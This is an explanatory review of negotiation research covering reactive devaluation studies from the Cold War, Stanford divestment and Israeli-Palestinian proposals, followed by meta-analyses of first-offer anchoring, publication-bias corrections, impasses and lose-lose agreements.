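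Ross reports that 90% of those who thought the plan was Reagan's judged it favourable to the United States or even-handed, compared with 80% of those who thought it came from the analysts and 44% of those who thought it was Gorbachev's.

Everyone judged the same plan, so differences in the terms cannot explain these gaps. The plan scored 10 points lower when attributed to analysts than when attributed to Reagan, and another 36 points lower when attributed to Gorbachev. Most of the 46-point gap between the two leaders was therefore a penalty for the Soviet source rather than loyalty to Reagan.

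The pedestrians in the survey may have drawn a reasonable inference from the plan's source. Someone might be 80% sure that the plan is not bad for the United States when it comes from neutral analysts. If Gorbachev was about five times as likely to propose a plan that was bad for the United States as one that was not, then by Bayes' rule, learning that the plan was his should cut that confidence to 44%. Many Americans in 1986 might have believed this about Gorbachev, and the pedestrians could not check how the plan would affect the balance of forces.

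### Concessions at Stanford

The next studies used a dispute that involved the participants more directly. Many Stanford students wanted the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa, which was then under apartheid. Stillinger and colleagues asked students to compare two compromises. Under "specific divestment", the university would immediately sell its shares in companies that dealt with the South African police or military. Under the "deadline" plan, a committee would monitor progress against apartheid, and the university would sell all the shares after two years if the committee was dissatisfied.

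Students thought less of a plan when they read that the university was about to adopt it. With the deadline plan about to be adopted, 85% ranked specific divestment as the bigger concession. That fell to 40% when specific divestment was about to be adopted, and was 69% when students read nothing about an imminent decision.

Because the researchers varied which plan was on offer, the result cannot be due to one plan being better. If general annoyance with the university lowered students' opinion of both plans equally, it would not change how they ranked the plans, so it would not explain the result either.

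However, students were asked which plan was the bigger concession, and the university's choice is good evidence about that, because an institution under pressure will usually prefer to give up less. Suppose students were 69% sure that specific divestment was the bigger concession, and thought the university was three times as likely to choose the smaller concession as the bigger one. They should then be 87% sure after hearing that it had chosen the deadline plan, and 43% sure after hearing that it had chosen specific divestment. In the study, 85% and 40% of students, respectively, judged specific divestment to be the bigger concession. These are shares of students rather than degrees of confidence, so the match is only suggestive, but fully rational students could have produced a similar result.

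Answering a questionnaire about a decision that somebody else will make is also quite different from bargaining, so Stillinger and colleagues had students negotiate the dispute in the laboratory. This removes the worry that the effect depends on reading about an offer rather than receiving one. The effect was still in the direction of devaluation, but Ross called it unimpressive. This study is the most like a negotiation in the series, so its result is a reason not to assume that the large gaps in the surveys would also appear in actual negotiations.

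The researchers then studied a real offer. They surveyed students about a divestment plan before the university announced it and again afterwards, and students rated the plan lower once the university had proposed it. Because the announcement was real, the drop could not be explained by students disbelieving a made-up one. But the researchers could not control what else happened between the two surveys. Campus activists, for instance, may have pointed out flaws in the plan, and students they convinced would have lowered their ratings whoever had proposed it.

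A role-play described in Ross's chapter avoids the politics and the passage of time. Students imagined a dispute with a professor, who granted them either money or authorship. Here too, they valued a concession less when the professor granted it than when the professor granted the other one.

This inference is harder to defend than the ranking of the divestment plans. A student may reasonably suspect that the professor granted whatever was easier to give. But a professor may lose almost nothing by adding a name to an article and still help the student's career a great deal, and a sum of money buys the same things whoever pays it. A student who concludes that a concession is worth little to them because the professor lost little by making it is assuming a fixed pie. The study's weakness is that nobody had really done the work or stood to receive anything.

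Stillinger and colleagues had a manuscript on reactive devaluation under review at a psychology journal in 1991, but researchers know several of these founding studies mainly through Ross's 1995 chapter. The lack of fuller published reports matters more for the smaller differences. If each group had 50 people, for example, the margin of error would be about 17 points for the 45-point difference between the two divestment conditions and about 18 for the 36-point difference between the analysts and Gorbachev. The 10-point difference between Reagan and the analysts would have a margin of about 14, so it could easily be chance.

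### Plans from Israelis and Palestinians

Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, tested reactive devaluation among people living through a violent conflict. In their first study, Israeli Jews read a peace plan that the Israeli side had written. They judged it less favourably when they thought the Palestinians had written it than when they thought their own government had. This nearly reverses the arms survey, in which the plan really was the adversary's. Because no Palestinian had drafted the text, a hidden trap set by Palestinian negotiators could not explain the lower ratings. The readers did not know that, so their suspicion could have been reasonable even though it was misplaced.

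The second study showed a Palestinian plan to Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs. Both groups rated the plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. A shared belief that Palestinian negotiators are less competent or less honest than Israeli ones cannot explain this result, because it would have led both groups to prefer the plan when it was labelled Israeli. A study of only one group could not have ruled out that explanation.

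Maoz and colleagues also asked about a proposal they attributed to the Israeli government, which was then dovish, meaning relatively willing to make concessions for peace. Israeli Arabs saw it as relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, and so did Jewish hawks, who opposed such concessions. Taken at face value, these judgments contradict each other, since each group thought the other was getting the better deal. Jewish doves did not share this reaction.

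The difference between hawks and doves suggests that "the other side" can include people from one's own nation. To a hawk, a dovish government is a domestic opponent that may give away too much, while a dove who shares the government's aims has less reason to be suspicious. Readers may therefore be using the labels "Israeli" and "Palestinian" to judge how closely an author's goals match their own. This also means that a government can face reactive devaluation from its own citizens when it brings home an agreement.

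In their third study, Maoz and colleagues looked at whether people interpret the terms of a proposal differently depending on who wrote it. Peace plans leave much to interpretation. One plan in a later experiment called for "supportive measures provided by Israel" while Palestinians worked to stop violence. Readers may picture some training and equipment if they think an Israeli delegation wrote this, but large payments or the release of prisoners if they think a Palestinian delegation did. If so, the two groups are rating different plans, and a lower rating might be an accurate judgement of the worse one.

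The experiments are usually described as having everyone evaluate the same proposal. Everyone sees the same words, but people may interpret them differently depending on who they think made the proposal, so they may not be evaluating the same thing. However, a link between interpretations and ratings does not establish which comes first. People who already dislike a plan may interpret its vaguer clauses unfavorably to justify their dislike.

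Outsiders who favor one side can react similarly. Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon, quoted in Econlib (2015), describe an experiment in which pro-Israel Americans saw a hypothetical peace proposal as biased toward the Palestinians when they thought Palestinians had written it, but as even-handed when they thought Israelis had. These Americans would not have had to live under the agreement, so the effect does not require fear for one's own safety.

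### A replication, and an unexpected effect of language

Two decades after Maoz and colleagues, another team repeated the comparison while studying something else. Grant and colleagues (2022), in *Lingua Franca as a Hidden Barrier to Conflict Resolution*, wanted to know whether it matters if negotiators use a shared foreign language. In their first study, 307 Jewish Israelis read a plan for security cooperation in either Hebrew or English, and the researchers named either an Israeli or a Palestinian delegation as its author. Participants had to identify the author correctly to stay in the study. They then rated the plan and the delegation on scales from 1 to 9. These are the averages:

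| Supposed author | Language | Good for Israel | Good for Palestinians | Opinion of the delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli | Hebrew | 6.32 | 5.88 | 6.65 |
| Israeli | English | 5.19 | 5.27 | 5.83 |
| Palestinian | Hebrew | 5.57 | 6.76 | 4.78 |
| Palestinian | English | 4.55 | 6.72 | 4.18 |

With the two languages combined, the plan scored 5.09 for Israel when it was attributed to a Palestinian author and 5.78 when it was attributed to an Israeli one, on an index that included how far participants agreed with it. The gap of 0.69 is about a third of a standard deviation, which is clearly distinguishable from zero but much smaller than a fall from 90% to 44%. Participants also rated the plan as better for Palestinians when it had the Palestinian label, at 6.74 rather than 5.59.

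The replication is useful because it is recent, fairly large and fully reported, but it has limits. Grant and colleagues preregistered only their second study, in which the proposal had only a Palestinian author, so the comparison between authors had no preregistered analysis plan. The sample was also more secular, educated and left-wing than the Jewish Israeli population.

Like the first study by Maoz and colleagues, this one did not test a proposal attributed to a neutral author. Some of the 0.69-point gap may therefore be a bonus for the home side rather than a penalty for the adversary. In the arms survey, that bonus was 10 of the 46 points, so the penalty probably accounts for most of the gap here too, but this is a guess based on a different conflict.

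In this study, the effect of who was said to have written the proposal did not depend on participants' politics, unlike the reaction to the dovish government in the 2002 study. The two results are compatible because Maoz and colleagues named a government whose policies hawks opposed, while Grant and colleagues referred only to an Israeli delegation, which hawks could imagine was on their side.

Language had a larger effect than authorship in the first study. The plan scored 1.07 points lower for Israel in English than in Hebrew, and an Israeli plan in English scored slightly lower than a Palestinian plan in Hebrew. Two further studies, with 411 and 798 people, used only Palestinian authors. Participants again rated the English version lower, by 0.49 and 0.65 points.

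The language effect lowered ratings of both sides' plans, so it is not reactive devaluation, but it makes real rejections harder to interpret. An adversary's offer often arrives in a foreign language and the home side's does not, so someone comparing reactions to the two could mistake an effect of the language for an effect of the author. Difficulty with English does not seem to fully explain the lower ratings. In the third study, some participants read a Palestinian account of the First Intifada, the uprising that began in 1987, instead of the plan, and they rated it about the same in both languages.

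In her dissertation, *The Impact of Communication Medium on Negotiation During Conflict*, Grant (2023) went on to vary a speaker's accent. Jewish Israelis judged the plan worse for their side when a Palestinian delegate presented it in Hebrew with a heavy Arabic accent than when the delegate sounded more like a native speaker. A mild accent made no detectable difference. The delegate was Palestinian in every version, so nationality cannot explain the result. Listeners also judged the speaker with the heavy accent as less warm and lower in status.

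### When the other side says yes

People can also devalue their own side's proposal after hearing how the opponent reacted. Maoz (2006), in *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession*, gave Israeli Jews a news report about an Israeli concession. They viewed the concession more favorably if the report said that the Palestinians had rejected it than if it said that they had accepted it. Maoz calls this "reactive reevaluation".

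Here the author is the same in both versions, which removes any suspicion about the drafter's motives. The other side's acceptance still gives information about its preferences. If a buyer instantly accepts a seller's price of $48, the seller may reasonably wonder whether the buyer would have paid $55. Israelis who heard that the Palestinians had accepted could similarly have wondered whether Israel had offered more than it needed to. They would then have reason to regret the size of the offer, but little reason to think the concession itself had become worse for Israel, unless one side's gain has to be the other's loss.

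The news report affected doves but not hawks, which at first looks like the opposite of the 2002 result. Hawks may have already disliked the concession so much that hearing of its acceptance could hardly lower their opinion. Doves had more room to change their minds. Together, the two studies give reason not to treat hawks as generally more prone to this bias.

This creates a practical difficulty because an agreement requires the other side to accept, and that acceptance made these readers think less of the concession.

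### Why an offer might lose value

Psychologists have proposed at least six causes for these results. The causes can operate together, and most of the experiments are consistent with more than one of them.

The simplest explanation for reactive devaluation is that people draw inferences from the source of an offer. They ask why an opponent would make it and conclude that it must serve the opponent's interests. This fits the pattern in Grant and colleagues' first study, where the Palestinian label made the plan seem both worse for Israel and better for Palestinians. It also fits the news experiment, in which readers learned only that the opponent liked the terms. Some discount of this kind is legitimate, as the earlier Bayesian example showed.

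Inference is a weaker explanation in the case of the professor's money, because its value to the student is plain. It also does not explain the effect of language. In Grant and colleagues' second study, participants thought the Palestinian delegation was acting less in its own interest when the plan was in English than when it was in Hebrew (average ratings of 5.87 and 6.46), yet they thought the English version was worse for Israel. If they had been judging the plan by the delegation's motives, they should have thought the English version was better for Israel.

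A more emotional possibility is that people want their opinions to be consistent. Liking a plan from someone they dislike is uncomfortable, and lowering their opinion of the plan removes the discomfort, without their having to infer anything about hidden terms. Participants in Grant and colleagues' first study did like the Palestinian delegation much less than the Israeli one, by nearly two points out of a possible eight, and the effects of a heavy accent are also consistent with this explanation.

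*Intergroup Sentiments, Political Identity, and Their Influence on Responses* (Kahn, Liberman and colleagues, 2016) provides related evidence from two studies of Jewish Israeli students. Students who felt more hatred and anger toward Palestinians, or less compassion or guilt, generally responded more negatively to a generic peace plan and to smaller proposals for cooperation. They also rated supporters of such plans as less wise and patriotic. Most of the associations between overall sentiment and these responses remained after the researchers controlled for political identity. This suggests that hostility is more than a sign of being right-wing, but it does not establish that hostility causes the lower ratings. Concluding that cooperation is dangerous may also make someone feel less compassion.

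Grant and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence, because they measured feelings after varying the language. In their third study, people who read the Palestinian plan in English reported more hatred than those who read it in Hebrew (3.17 compared with 2.63) and less sympathy (3.91 compared with 4.37). But their opinions of the delegation were almost identical. So a plan can arouse worse feelings, and seem like a worse deal, without making readers like its author any less. If people judge a plan to be worse because that is consistent with their dislike, the dislike must sometimes be a general feeling about the conflict and not a view of the particular negotiators.

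Another explanation comes from reactance theory, according to which people resist pressure on their freedom to choose and find an option more attractive when someone takes it away. A university that adopts the deadline plan in effect withdraws specific divestment, which may then seem more desirable. This explanation fits the divestment and professor studies well, because in both one concession was available and another was not. It explains little about the arms survey, because neither Gorbachev's plan nor Reagan's came with a rejected alternative.

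In *Dynamic Valuation*, Curhan, Neale and Ross (2004) tested the prediction in face-to-face negotiations over student loan terms, with participants playing either a student or a financial aid officer. The officers thought less of the proposals they received, as reactance theory predicts, but the students did not. If people generally devalued whatever they were offered, both groups should have done so. Perhaps the officers, who had the money, were more likely to feel pressured by a student's proposal, though the roles also differed in other ways.

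Participants in both roles also came to like proposals more after offering or accepting them. Curhan and colleagues attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with one's own actions. This effect complicates any experiment that compares "our" proposal with "theirs". Suppose a negotiator initially rates two proposals at 6, then offers one and receives the other. If the rating of the offered proposal rises to 7 and the other stays at 6, the ratings now differ even though the negotiator hasn't devalued the proposal they received.

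Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, is a less convincing explanation because it doesn't depend on who made the proposal. If losses count double, an exchange in which each side gives up something worth 10 points and gets something worth 10 points feels like a loss of 10 to both. This would explain why people find balanced compromises disappointing, but the exchange would feel just as bad if a neutral analyst had suggested it, and 80% of the people in the arms survey thought the analysts' plan was at least even-handed. Loss aversion can make a proposal so unpopular that a small penalty for who proposed it is enough to get it rejected, but it doesn't explain the penalty itself.

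An offer can also raise the recipient's aspirations. A student who thought the university would never sell any shares may be delighted by the idea of selling some. Once the university announces that it will, the same student may decide it can be pushed into selling all of them, and the announced plan now looks meagre. That inference is often correct, since an opponent who has conceded once may well concede again. Raised aspirations are a natural explanation for the survey results before and after the real announcement. They fit the role-play less well, because higher hopes in general should make both concessions look smaller, not only the one the professor granted.

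The last proposed cause is closer scrutiny. A tenant who receives a 20-page lease from a distrusted landlord will probably look for the catch, and may find two vague clauses about repairs. If a friend had drafted the same lease, the tenant might not have looked. On this account, the tenant judges the landlord's lease more accurately, and the mistake is trusting the friend's version too much. A clear test would vary the named author of two proposals, one flawless and one with a planted defect. If scrutiny is the cause, naming an adversary as the author should lower people's opinion of the defective proposal more than their opinion of the flawless one. The differing interpretations that Maoz and colleagues investigated are compatible with scrutiny, but they could equally come from dislike or suspicion.

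Inference has the broadest support of these six causes, and it is the least clearly a bias. Dislike and the appeal of the withheld option each explain results that inference explains poorly. Petrowsky and colleagues measured the causes together for first offers, but none of the experiments here did so for these six, so their relative importance is unknown.

### Ratings, choices and agreements

A lower rating changes a settlement only if it puts the proposal below the recipient's best alternative. Nobody in the surveys had to choose between the proposal and a specific alternative. A pedestrian who thought Gorbachev's plan favoured the Soviet Union might still have preferred it to an arms race.

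Some experiments came closer to a choice. *Psychological Barriers to Litigation Settlement* (Korobkin and Guthrie, 1994) reports nine laboratory experiments in which nearly 450 people considered whether to accept a settlement offer or leave the dispute to a formal ruling. The experiments investigated reactive devaluation and two other psychological barriers, the framing of an offer and the desire for fair treatment. Korobkin and Guthrie concluded that considerations other than the expected value of a settlement can affect the decision. Because that conclusion rests on all three barriers, it is weak evidence of how strong reactive devaluation is. The participants were also deciding about disputes that were not their own, and they faced no legal bills if they chose wrongly.

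The student loan experiment went furthest, because pairs could either reach a real agreement within the exercise or fail to. Curhan and colleagues had some participants rate the possible proposals before the talks, and let some hold a brief discussion before exchanging offers. These steps changed how much participants' opinions of the proposals shifted and how often pairs agreed. In the working-paper version, Neale, Ross and Curhan (2002) also reported effects on satisfaction after the settlement.

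The experiment does not establish that the preparation affected the agreements by changing devaluation. A few minutes of conversation can build goodwill or reveal what the other person needs, and either could make agreement more likely even if people judged an offer the same way regardless of who made it. To isolate the effect of devaluation on settlements, researchers would have to vary the source of an offer while keeping the conversation, the terms and the alternatives the same, then record whether people accepted it.

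## What the pooled studies show

Many negotiation experiments involve only a few dozen people, so their results can disagree by chance alone. A meta-analysis combines earlier results into a single estimate and measures how much they differ. Researchers have pooled the evidence on first offers in detail and on missed joint gains more roughly. Nobody appears to have pooled the studies of reactive devaluation.

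### Putting studies on one scale

Experiments record results in different units, such as dollars, points, or ratings from 1 to 7. To compare them, researchers often convert each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples. Suppose bicycle sellers who make the first offer get $51 on average, those who wait get $49, and prices within each group have a standard deviation of $4. The $2 gap is half a standard deviation. With ten sellers in each group, the correction multiplies this by about 0.96, so g is 0.48.

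If prices follow a bell curve, a g of 0.42 means that a random price from the higher group exceeds a random price from the lower group about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. For a g of 1.14, the figure is 79%.

Other studies report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so an r of 0.5 corresponds to 25%.

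Researchers then average the results, giving more weight to the more precise studies. Suppose a study of 40 people gives a g of 0.8 and a study of 400 gives 0.2. If both estimate the same true effect, the larger study gets about ten times the weight, and the average is 0.25. But the true effect may differ between, say, selling a car and negotiating a salary. A random-effects model allows for this by adding the variance of the true effects to each study's own sampling variance, which makes the weights more equal. If the variance of the true effects is 0.32, as estimated for studies of moving first, the average of the two results is 0.46. Small studies can therefore have a large influence on a pooled estimate, which is a problem if small studies with disappointing results are never published.

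A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain the average effect is, and it narrows as studies accumulate. An 80% credibility interval is the range that should contain 80% of the true effects in different settings. If those effects vary widely, the interval stays wide however many studies there are, so it is the better guide to what might happen in a new setting.

### An early estimate for anchors

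Orr and Guthrie pooled studies available by the spring of 2004. They included only simulated negotiations and left out surveys in which people reacted to a hypothetical case. The 16 articles they used yielded 19 correlations between an anchor and the outcome, all at least 0.30. The average correlation was 0.497, so anchors accounted for about a quarter of the variation in outcomes.

Orr and Guthrie explained the correlation of 0.5 as meaning that the final price rises by roughly 50 cents for each extra dollar in the opening offer. That is correct only if opening offers and final prices have the same standard deviation. If the standard deviation for a bicycle is $8 for opening offers and $4 for final prices, a correlation of 0.5 means a rise of 25 cents per dollar.

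The correlation was 0.54 when recipients knew little apart from the anchor and 0.38 when they also knew something about the other side's position. It was 0.51 for novices and 0.37 for people with relevant professional experience. Both differences are plausible, but Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021) note in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* that neither was statistically significant.

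Orr and Guthrie also calculated that it would take 113 unpublished studies with no effect to make their average statistically insignificant. About 19 such studies, however, would be enough to halve the average. Their sample mixed first offers with other anchors, such as the tip about the truck seller's alternative, so the average does not isolate the effect of an opponent's offer.

### First offers in 90 studies

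In addition to their experiments on scripted sellers, Petrowsky and colleagues conducted a much larger meta-analysis of work available by the end of March 2025. They screened 4,175 search results and kept 60 articles, which reported 90 studies with 16,334 participants and 374 effects. They excluded anchors that were random numbers or third parties' estimates, so every remaining anchor was an offer from one of the parties. In the table, a positive g means that the person who moved first or opened more ambitiously got a better result.

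| Comparison | Studies | Average g | 80% credibility interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlements of first and second movers | 28 | 0.42 | −0.32 to 1.16 |
| Correlation of first offer and settlement (r = 0.62) | 34 | 1.56 | 0.29 to 2.83 |
| Settlements after ambitious and moderate offers | 38 | 1.14 | −0.12 to 2.40 |
| Deals reached after ambitious and moderate offers | 7 | −0.42 | −0.83 to −0.01 |
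| Recipient's subjective value | 15 | −0.40 | −0.64 to −0.17 |

For studies that stopped at the recipient's counteroffer, Petrowsky and colleagues counted the counteroffer as the settlement. They found no significant difference between effects on counteroffers and effects on final agreements.

Many of the 374 effects are not independent of each other. One paper by Maaravi and Segal supplies 69 of them because it compares every pair among as many as seven opening prices. Petrowsky and colleagues used robust variance estimation to account for such overlaps.

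The credibility interval for the effect of moving first extends well below zero. If the true effects follow a bell curve, going first would hurt in nearly a quarter of settings. Wording alone can reverse the effect. In one of the experiments on offers and requests, going first helped when first movers phrased their proposal as an offer (g = 1.33) and hurt when they phrased it as a request (g = −1.31).

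The correlation of 0.62 is weaker evidence of anchoring than it looks because negotiators chose those opening offers themselves, as in the plant experiments. The comparison of ambitious and moderate offers avoids this problem because the experimenters set the offers.

The size of the anchoring effect depends on how far apart the experimenters set the opening offers. Petrowsky and colleagues estimate that each extra percentage point between two openings adds 0.045 to g, so an opening 10% above another should produce a g of about 0.45. In one experiment by Leib and colleagues, openings of $350,200 and $150,200 gave a g of 17.09, while openings of $351,000 and $349,000 gave 0.03. The average of 1.14 therefore partly reflects the prices that experimenters chose, and a seller cannot use it to predict the effect of raising an asking price by a given amount.

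### How the effects change with more issues

Petrowsky and colleagues also compared negotiations with different numbers of issues. These are the average values of g:

| Comparison | One issue | Two issues | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All effects on settlements | 1.17 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| First and second movers | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| First offer and settlement | 1.87 | 0.47 | 1.23 |
| Ambitious and moderate offers | 1.19 | none | 0.68 |

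First offers matter less when a negotiation covers several issues than when it covers one. However, the effect is about twice as large for three or more issues as for two. Only five studies had two issues, so the smaller effect there may be due to chance.

The top row probably exaggerates the contrast because it mixes different kinds of comparison. Studies that compare ambitious with moderate offers find large effects, and 35 single-issue studies made that comparison, but only three studies with three or more issues did. Within each kind of comparison, the effects are still smaller when there are more issues, but only the drop in the correlation is statistically significant.

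A smaller effect makes sense because a recipient who dislikes an opening package can ask for a trade instead of arguing about one number. The harm to the recipient's satisfaction also seems smaller when the issues allow joint gains (g = −0.16, compared with −0.49 in purely distributive negotiations), though this difference could be due to chance. All seven studies of impasses involved a single issue, so they provide no evidence about whether ambitious packages cause impasses in talks over several issues.

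### Results that never reached a journal

Journals have tended to prefer statistically significant results, and researchers may not submit the others. This publication bias can make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose going first makes no difference, and many teams test it with 40 people each. By chance, about one in 40 teams will find a significant advantage. If only those teams publish, the average published g will be about 0.74. With 400 people in each study, it would be about 0.23, because a larger study can reach significance with a smaller difference.

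A surplus of large effects in small studies is therefore a warning sign, and the studies of moving first that Petrowsky and colleagues list have such a surplus. Every comparison with a sample above 100 gave a g between −0.49 and 0.63, while every g above 1 came from a sample of 60 or fewer. Results from small samples vary more in both directions, but more than 20 of these effects were above 1 and only four were below −1.

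Petrowsky and colleagues looked for unpublished work by posting calls for data and writing to 44 authors. These efforts, together with a search of reference lists, added only two of the 60 articles. They then applied seven statistical tests for bias to each kind of effect. Four of the tests can produce a corrected estimate:

| Method | Moving first (0.42 before correction) | First offer and settlement (1.56) | Ambitious offers (1.14) |
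|---|---|---|---|
| Selection model | −0.03 | no bias found | no bias found |
| Bayesian averaging | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Regression on precision | −0.13 | 1.44 | 0.32 |
| Trim and fill | 0.32 | no bias found | no bias found |

The selection model estimates how much more likely significant results are to be published, then corrects for the missing nonsignificant ones. Bayesian averaging combines 36 models that make different assumptions about bias. PET-PEESE, a regression on precision, extends the trend across study sizes to a hypothetical study with no sampling error. Trim and fill adds mirror images of the small studies that make the results lopsided. Petrowsky and colleagues warn that the last two methods may be unreliable when true effects vary as much as these do.

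This warning matters most for the effect of moving first. Only the trim-and-fill correction still gives a significantly positive estimate (0.32). The selection model and Bayesian averaging, which Petrowsky and colleagues trust more, put the average close to zero. But these estimates are imprecise. The selection model's confidence interval runs from −0.45 to 0.40, so a moderate advantage is still possible.

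For ambitious offers, the corrected estimates are 0.32, which is statistically significant, and 0.56, which is not, because its interval (−0.02 to 1.19) includes zero. The selection model showed no bias for these offers, which would leave the estimate at the original 1.14. Of the tests that don't give a corrected estimate, one showed more significant results than expected for all three effects on settlements, and another showed signs of bias in two of them.

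A p-curve test suggests that at least some of these effects are real. The significant p-values clustered near zero for every kind of effect, whereas they would have spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 if all the significant results were false positives. The average effect of moving first could still be close to zero if going first helps in some settings and hurts in others.

The claim that ambitious offers lead to better settlements for the person making them is therefore better supported than the claim that negotiators should move first. The two large preregistered experiments, which varied how ambitious the opening offer was but never let the buyer open, also support the claim about ambitious offers. Only six of the 90 pooled studies were preregistered. The size of the benefit remains uncertain, since the plausible averages range from about 0.3 to over 1.

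Correcting for bias barely changes the estimated downsides of ambitious offers. Petrowsky and colleagues detected no bias in the impasse results, and the only adjustment to the estimated effect on subjective value moved it from −0.40 to −0.34. But with seven studies of impasses, these tests have little chance of detecting bias, so the impasse result is only weak evidence that there is none.

### Vignettes, laboratories and classrooms

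Statistical correction cannot fill the gaps in what the studies cover. Of the 374 effects, 366 come from vignettes, laboratory experiments or classroom exercises, and 357 come from one-time encounters. Of the 90 studies, 77 used samples from Western societies.

By the paper's classification, 126 of the 187 comparisons between ambitious and moderate offers come from written scenarios instead of live negotiations. Someone who types a counteroffer to an imaginary seller has no deal to lose and hears no argument in reply. Results were similar for counteroffers and final agreements, which suggests that this may not matter much within a study, but both kinds of result come overwhelmingly from artificial settings.

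### When ambitious offers end the talks

A negotiation that ends in an impasse has no final price, so many researchers have dropped these cases. According to the Program on Negotiation, Max Bazerman argues in a book that this makes aggressive first offers look better than they are. Petrowsky and colleagues raise the same concern.

Suppose a seller will accept no less than $40 and a buyer will pay no more than $60. If the seller makes a moderate opening offer, 90 of every 100 negotiations produce a deal, at an average price of $50. The seller gains an average of $10 per deal, or $9 per negotiation. With an ambitious opening offer, the average price rises to $52.50, but only 70 of every 100 negotiations produce a deal. The seller gains an average of $12.50 per deal, or $8.75 per negotiation. A study that counts only completed deals would show a $2.50 advantage for the ambitious offer, although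 it leaves the seller 25 cents worse off per negotiation.

The buyer gains $5.25 per negotiation instead of $9. The joint gain falls from $18 to $14 because $20 of surplus is lost each time a deal fails.

Leaving out impasses can make an opening offer appear to anchor prices when it doesn't. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $40. Half of buyers would pay up to $60 and settle at $50, while the other half would pay up to $50 and settle at $45, so the average price is $47.50. If an ambitious opening drives away the second half and doesn't affect the first, the average price among completed deals rises to $50, although no buyer pays more than before. The seller's average gain, counting impasses as zero, falls from $7.50 to $5.

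The pooled effect on impasses gives a rough estimate of how much more a seller must gain per deal to make up for the deals an ambitious opening loses. By a standard conversion, a g of −0.42 cuts the odds of a deal by slightly more than half. If 90% of moderate openings lead to a deal, about 81% of ambitious ones would. A seller who gains $10 per deal from moderate openings would then need $11.14 per deal from ambitious ones to break even. If only 70% of moderate openings lead to a deal, about 52% of ambitious ones would, and the seller would need $13.43. The extra gain needed is therefore smaller when the parties are very likely to agree anyway.

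These figures probably understate the risk of a very ambitious opening. Three of the 13 impasse effects come from comparing openings less than 0.3% apart, and two more from openings about 7% apart. All five are close to zero, as expected with such small differences. An experiment by Schweinsberg and colleagues compared openings of £280 and £140. Its effect on the final price was very large (g = 5.38), but the sample was only 35. The experiment's largest effect on impasses was −1.09, in a sample of 160.

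Bazerman also suggests that people in studies may be more eager to agree than real negotiators, in which case experiments would produce too few impasses. *Agreement Attraction and Impasse Aversion* provides evidence that people favor agreement for its own sake. Participants chose a disadvantageous option more often when it was labeled "Agreement" than when it was labeled "Option A". In a face-to-face negotiation, a substantial proportion accepted a deal worse than their best alternative, a mistake that left them worse off than an impasse would have. But real negotiators may also favor agreement in this way, so the result does not establish that impasses are more common outside the laboratory.

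### Anchoring without an opponent

The evidence for anchoring is strongest in simple estimation tasks. In 2014 the Many Labs project, led by Richard Klein, repeated several anchoring questions with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found large effects. Petrowsky and colleagues cite the project when they call anchoring one of the most robust findings in psychology. Participants estimated quantities such as the distance from San Francisco to New York, which most people are unsure of and have little stake in.

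The evidence on prices is less consistent. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) pooled 53 studies of how anchors affect what people will pay or accept for something. They report that the effects were strong and consistent in early experiments but weaker and less consistent in later ones. This is a reason not to treat anchoring's success in estimation tasks as proof that an arbitrary number can easily change a buyer's reservation price.

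Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 studies, with 8,549 participants, of how numbers such as a plaintiff's demand affect legal decisions about damages and prison terms. The average effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in studies without one. The second figure is probably larger because those studies compare a high anchor with a low one, and so count the pull in both directions. Bystranowski and colleagues also found some signs of publication bias. Jurors and judges don't need anyone's consent to the amount they set, whereas in a negotiation, a buyer influenced by a high demand can still encounter a seller who makes concessions.

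### Agreements that both sides could improve

Research on the fixed-pie assumption lacks a single, well-defined comparison like the one between high and low opening offers in anchoring research. Some researchers pool data on what negotiators believe about each other, and others pool only the agreements negotiators reach.

*Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviews 32 experiments in which people had compatible interests and concludes that lose-lose agreements are pervasive. A lose-lose agreement leaves both sides worse off than another agreement they could easily have made. One example is choosing the RAND XTR as the company car in the recruiter and candidate exercise.

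Their review compares people's judgements about each other's interests with the agreements that supposedly result, and looks at how practice affects each. They define the lose-lose effect as a mistaken belief combined with a poor agreement, but also report that people sometimes settle for the worse outcome even when they know their interests are compatible.

Negotiators can reach a poor agreement without holding a fixed-pie belief. A recruiter may know that the candidate also wants the LUX EX2 but pretend to be reluctant about it in order to win a concession on another issue. If the candidate then proposes the RAND XTR as a compromise, the recruiter may find it awkward to refuse. Negotiators can also hold the belief and still reach a good agreement, as did those who got the outcome both sides wanted and thought they had won it from an opponent.

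*Expanding the pie or spoiling the cake?* (Warsitzka, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined only outcomes, comparing joint gains across 38,063 negotiations and impasses across 21,271. The number of issues made no significant difference to joint gains up to three issues. Beyond three, more issues went with lower joint gains, but there was no detectable effect on impasses. Negotiation teachers often recommend adding issues because each one creates new opportunities for trade, but each also gives negotiators more information to handle.

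The amount of information grows quickly as issues are added. Three issues with five possible outcomes each allow 125 agreements, while eight allow 390,625. *On Solving Puzzles with Numerous Pieces* (Warsitzka, 2020), an earlier version of the analysis, proposes that negotiators cope by dividing the issues into small packages and settling each one separately. They then miss trades between packages. If vacation is in one package and moving expenses in another, the recruiter and the candidate may compromise on both without noticing that they could trade one for the other.

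Warsitzka predicted that joint outcomes would start to suffer between four and seven issues, but the later finding puts the threshold slightly lower. The idea of packages has some experimental support. When participants negotiated eight issues in packages of two or four, package size made no difference as long as the worthwhile trades were inside the packages.

The pooled comparison is weaker evidence than its sample size suggests. When Warsitzka wrote the earlier version, only six studies had varied the number of issues directly, and three of those came from the same article. Warsitzka therefore compared average results across different simulations. An eight-issue job negotiation may differ from a three-issue sale in its instructions, participants and time limit as well as its number of issues, and any of these could affect joint gains.

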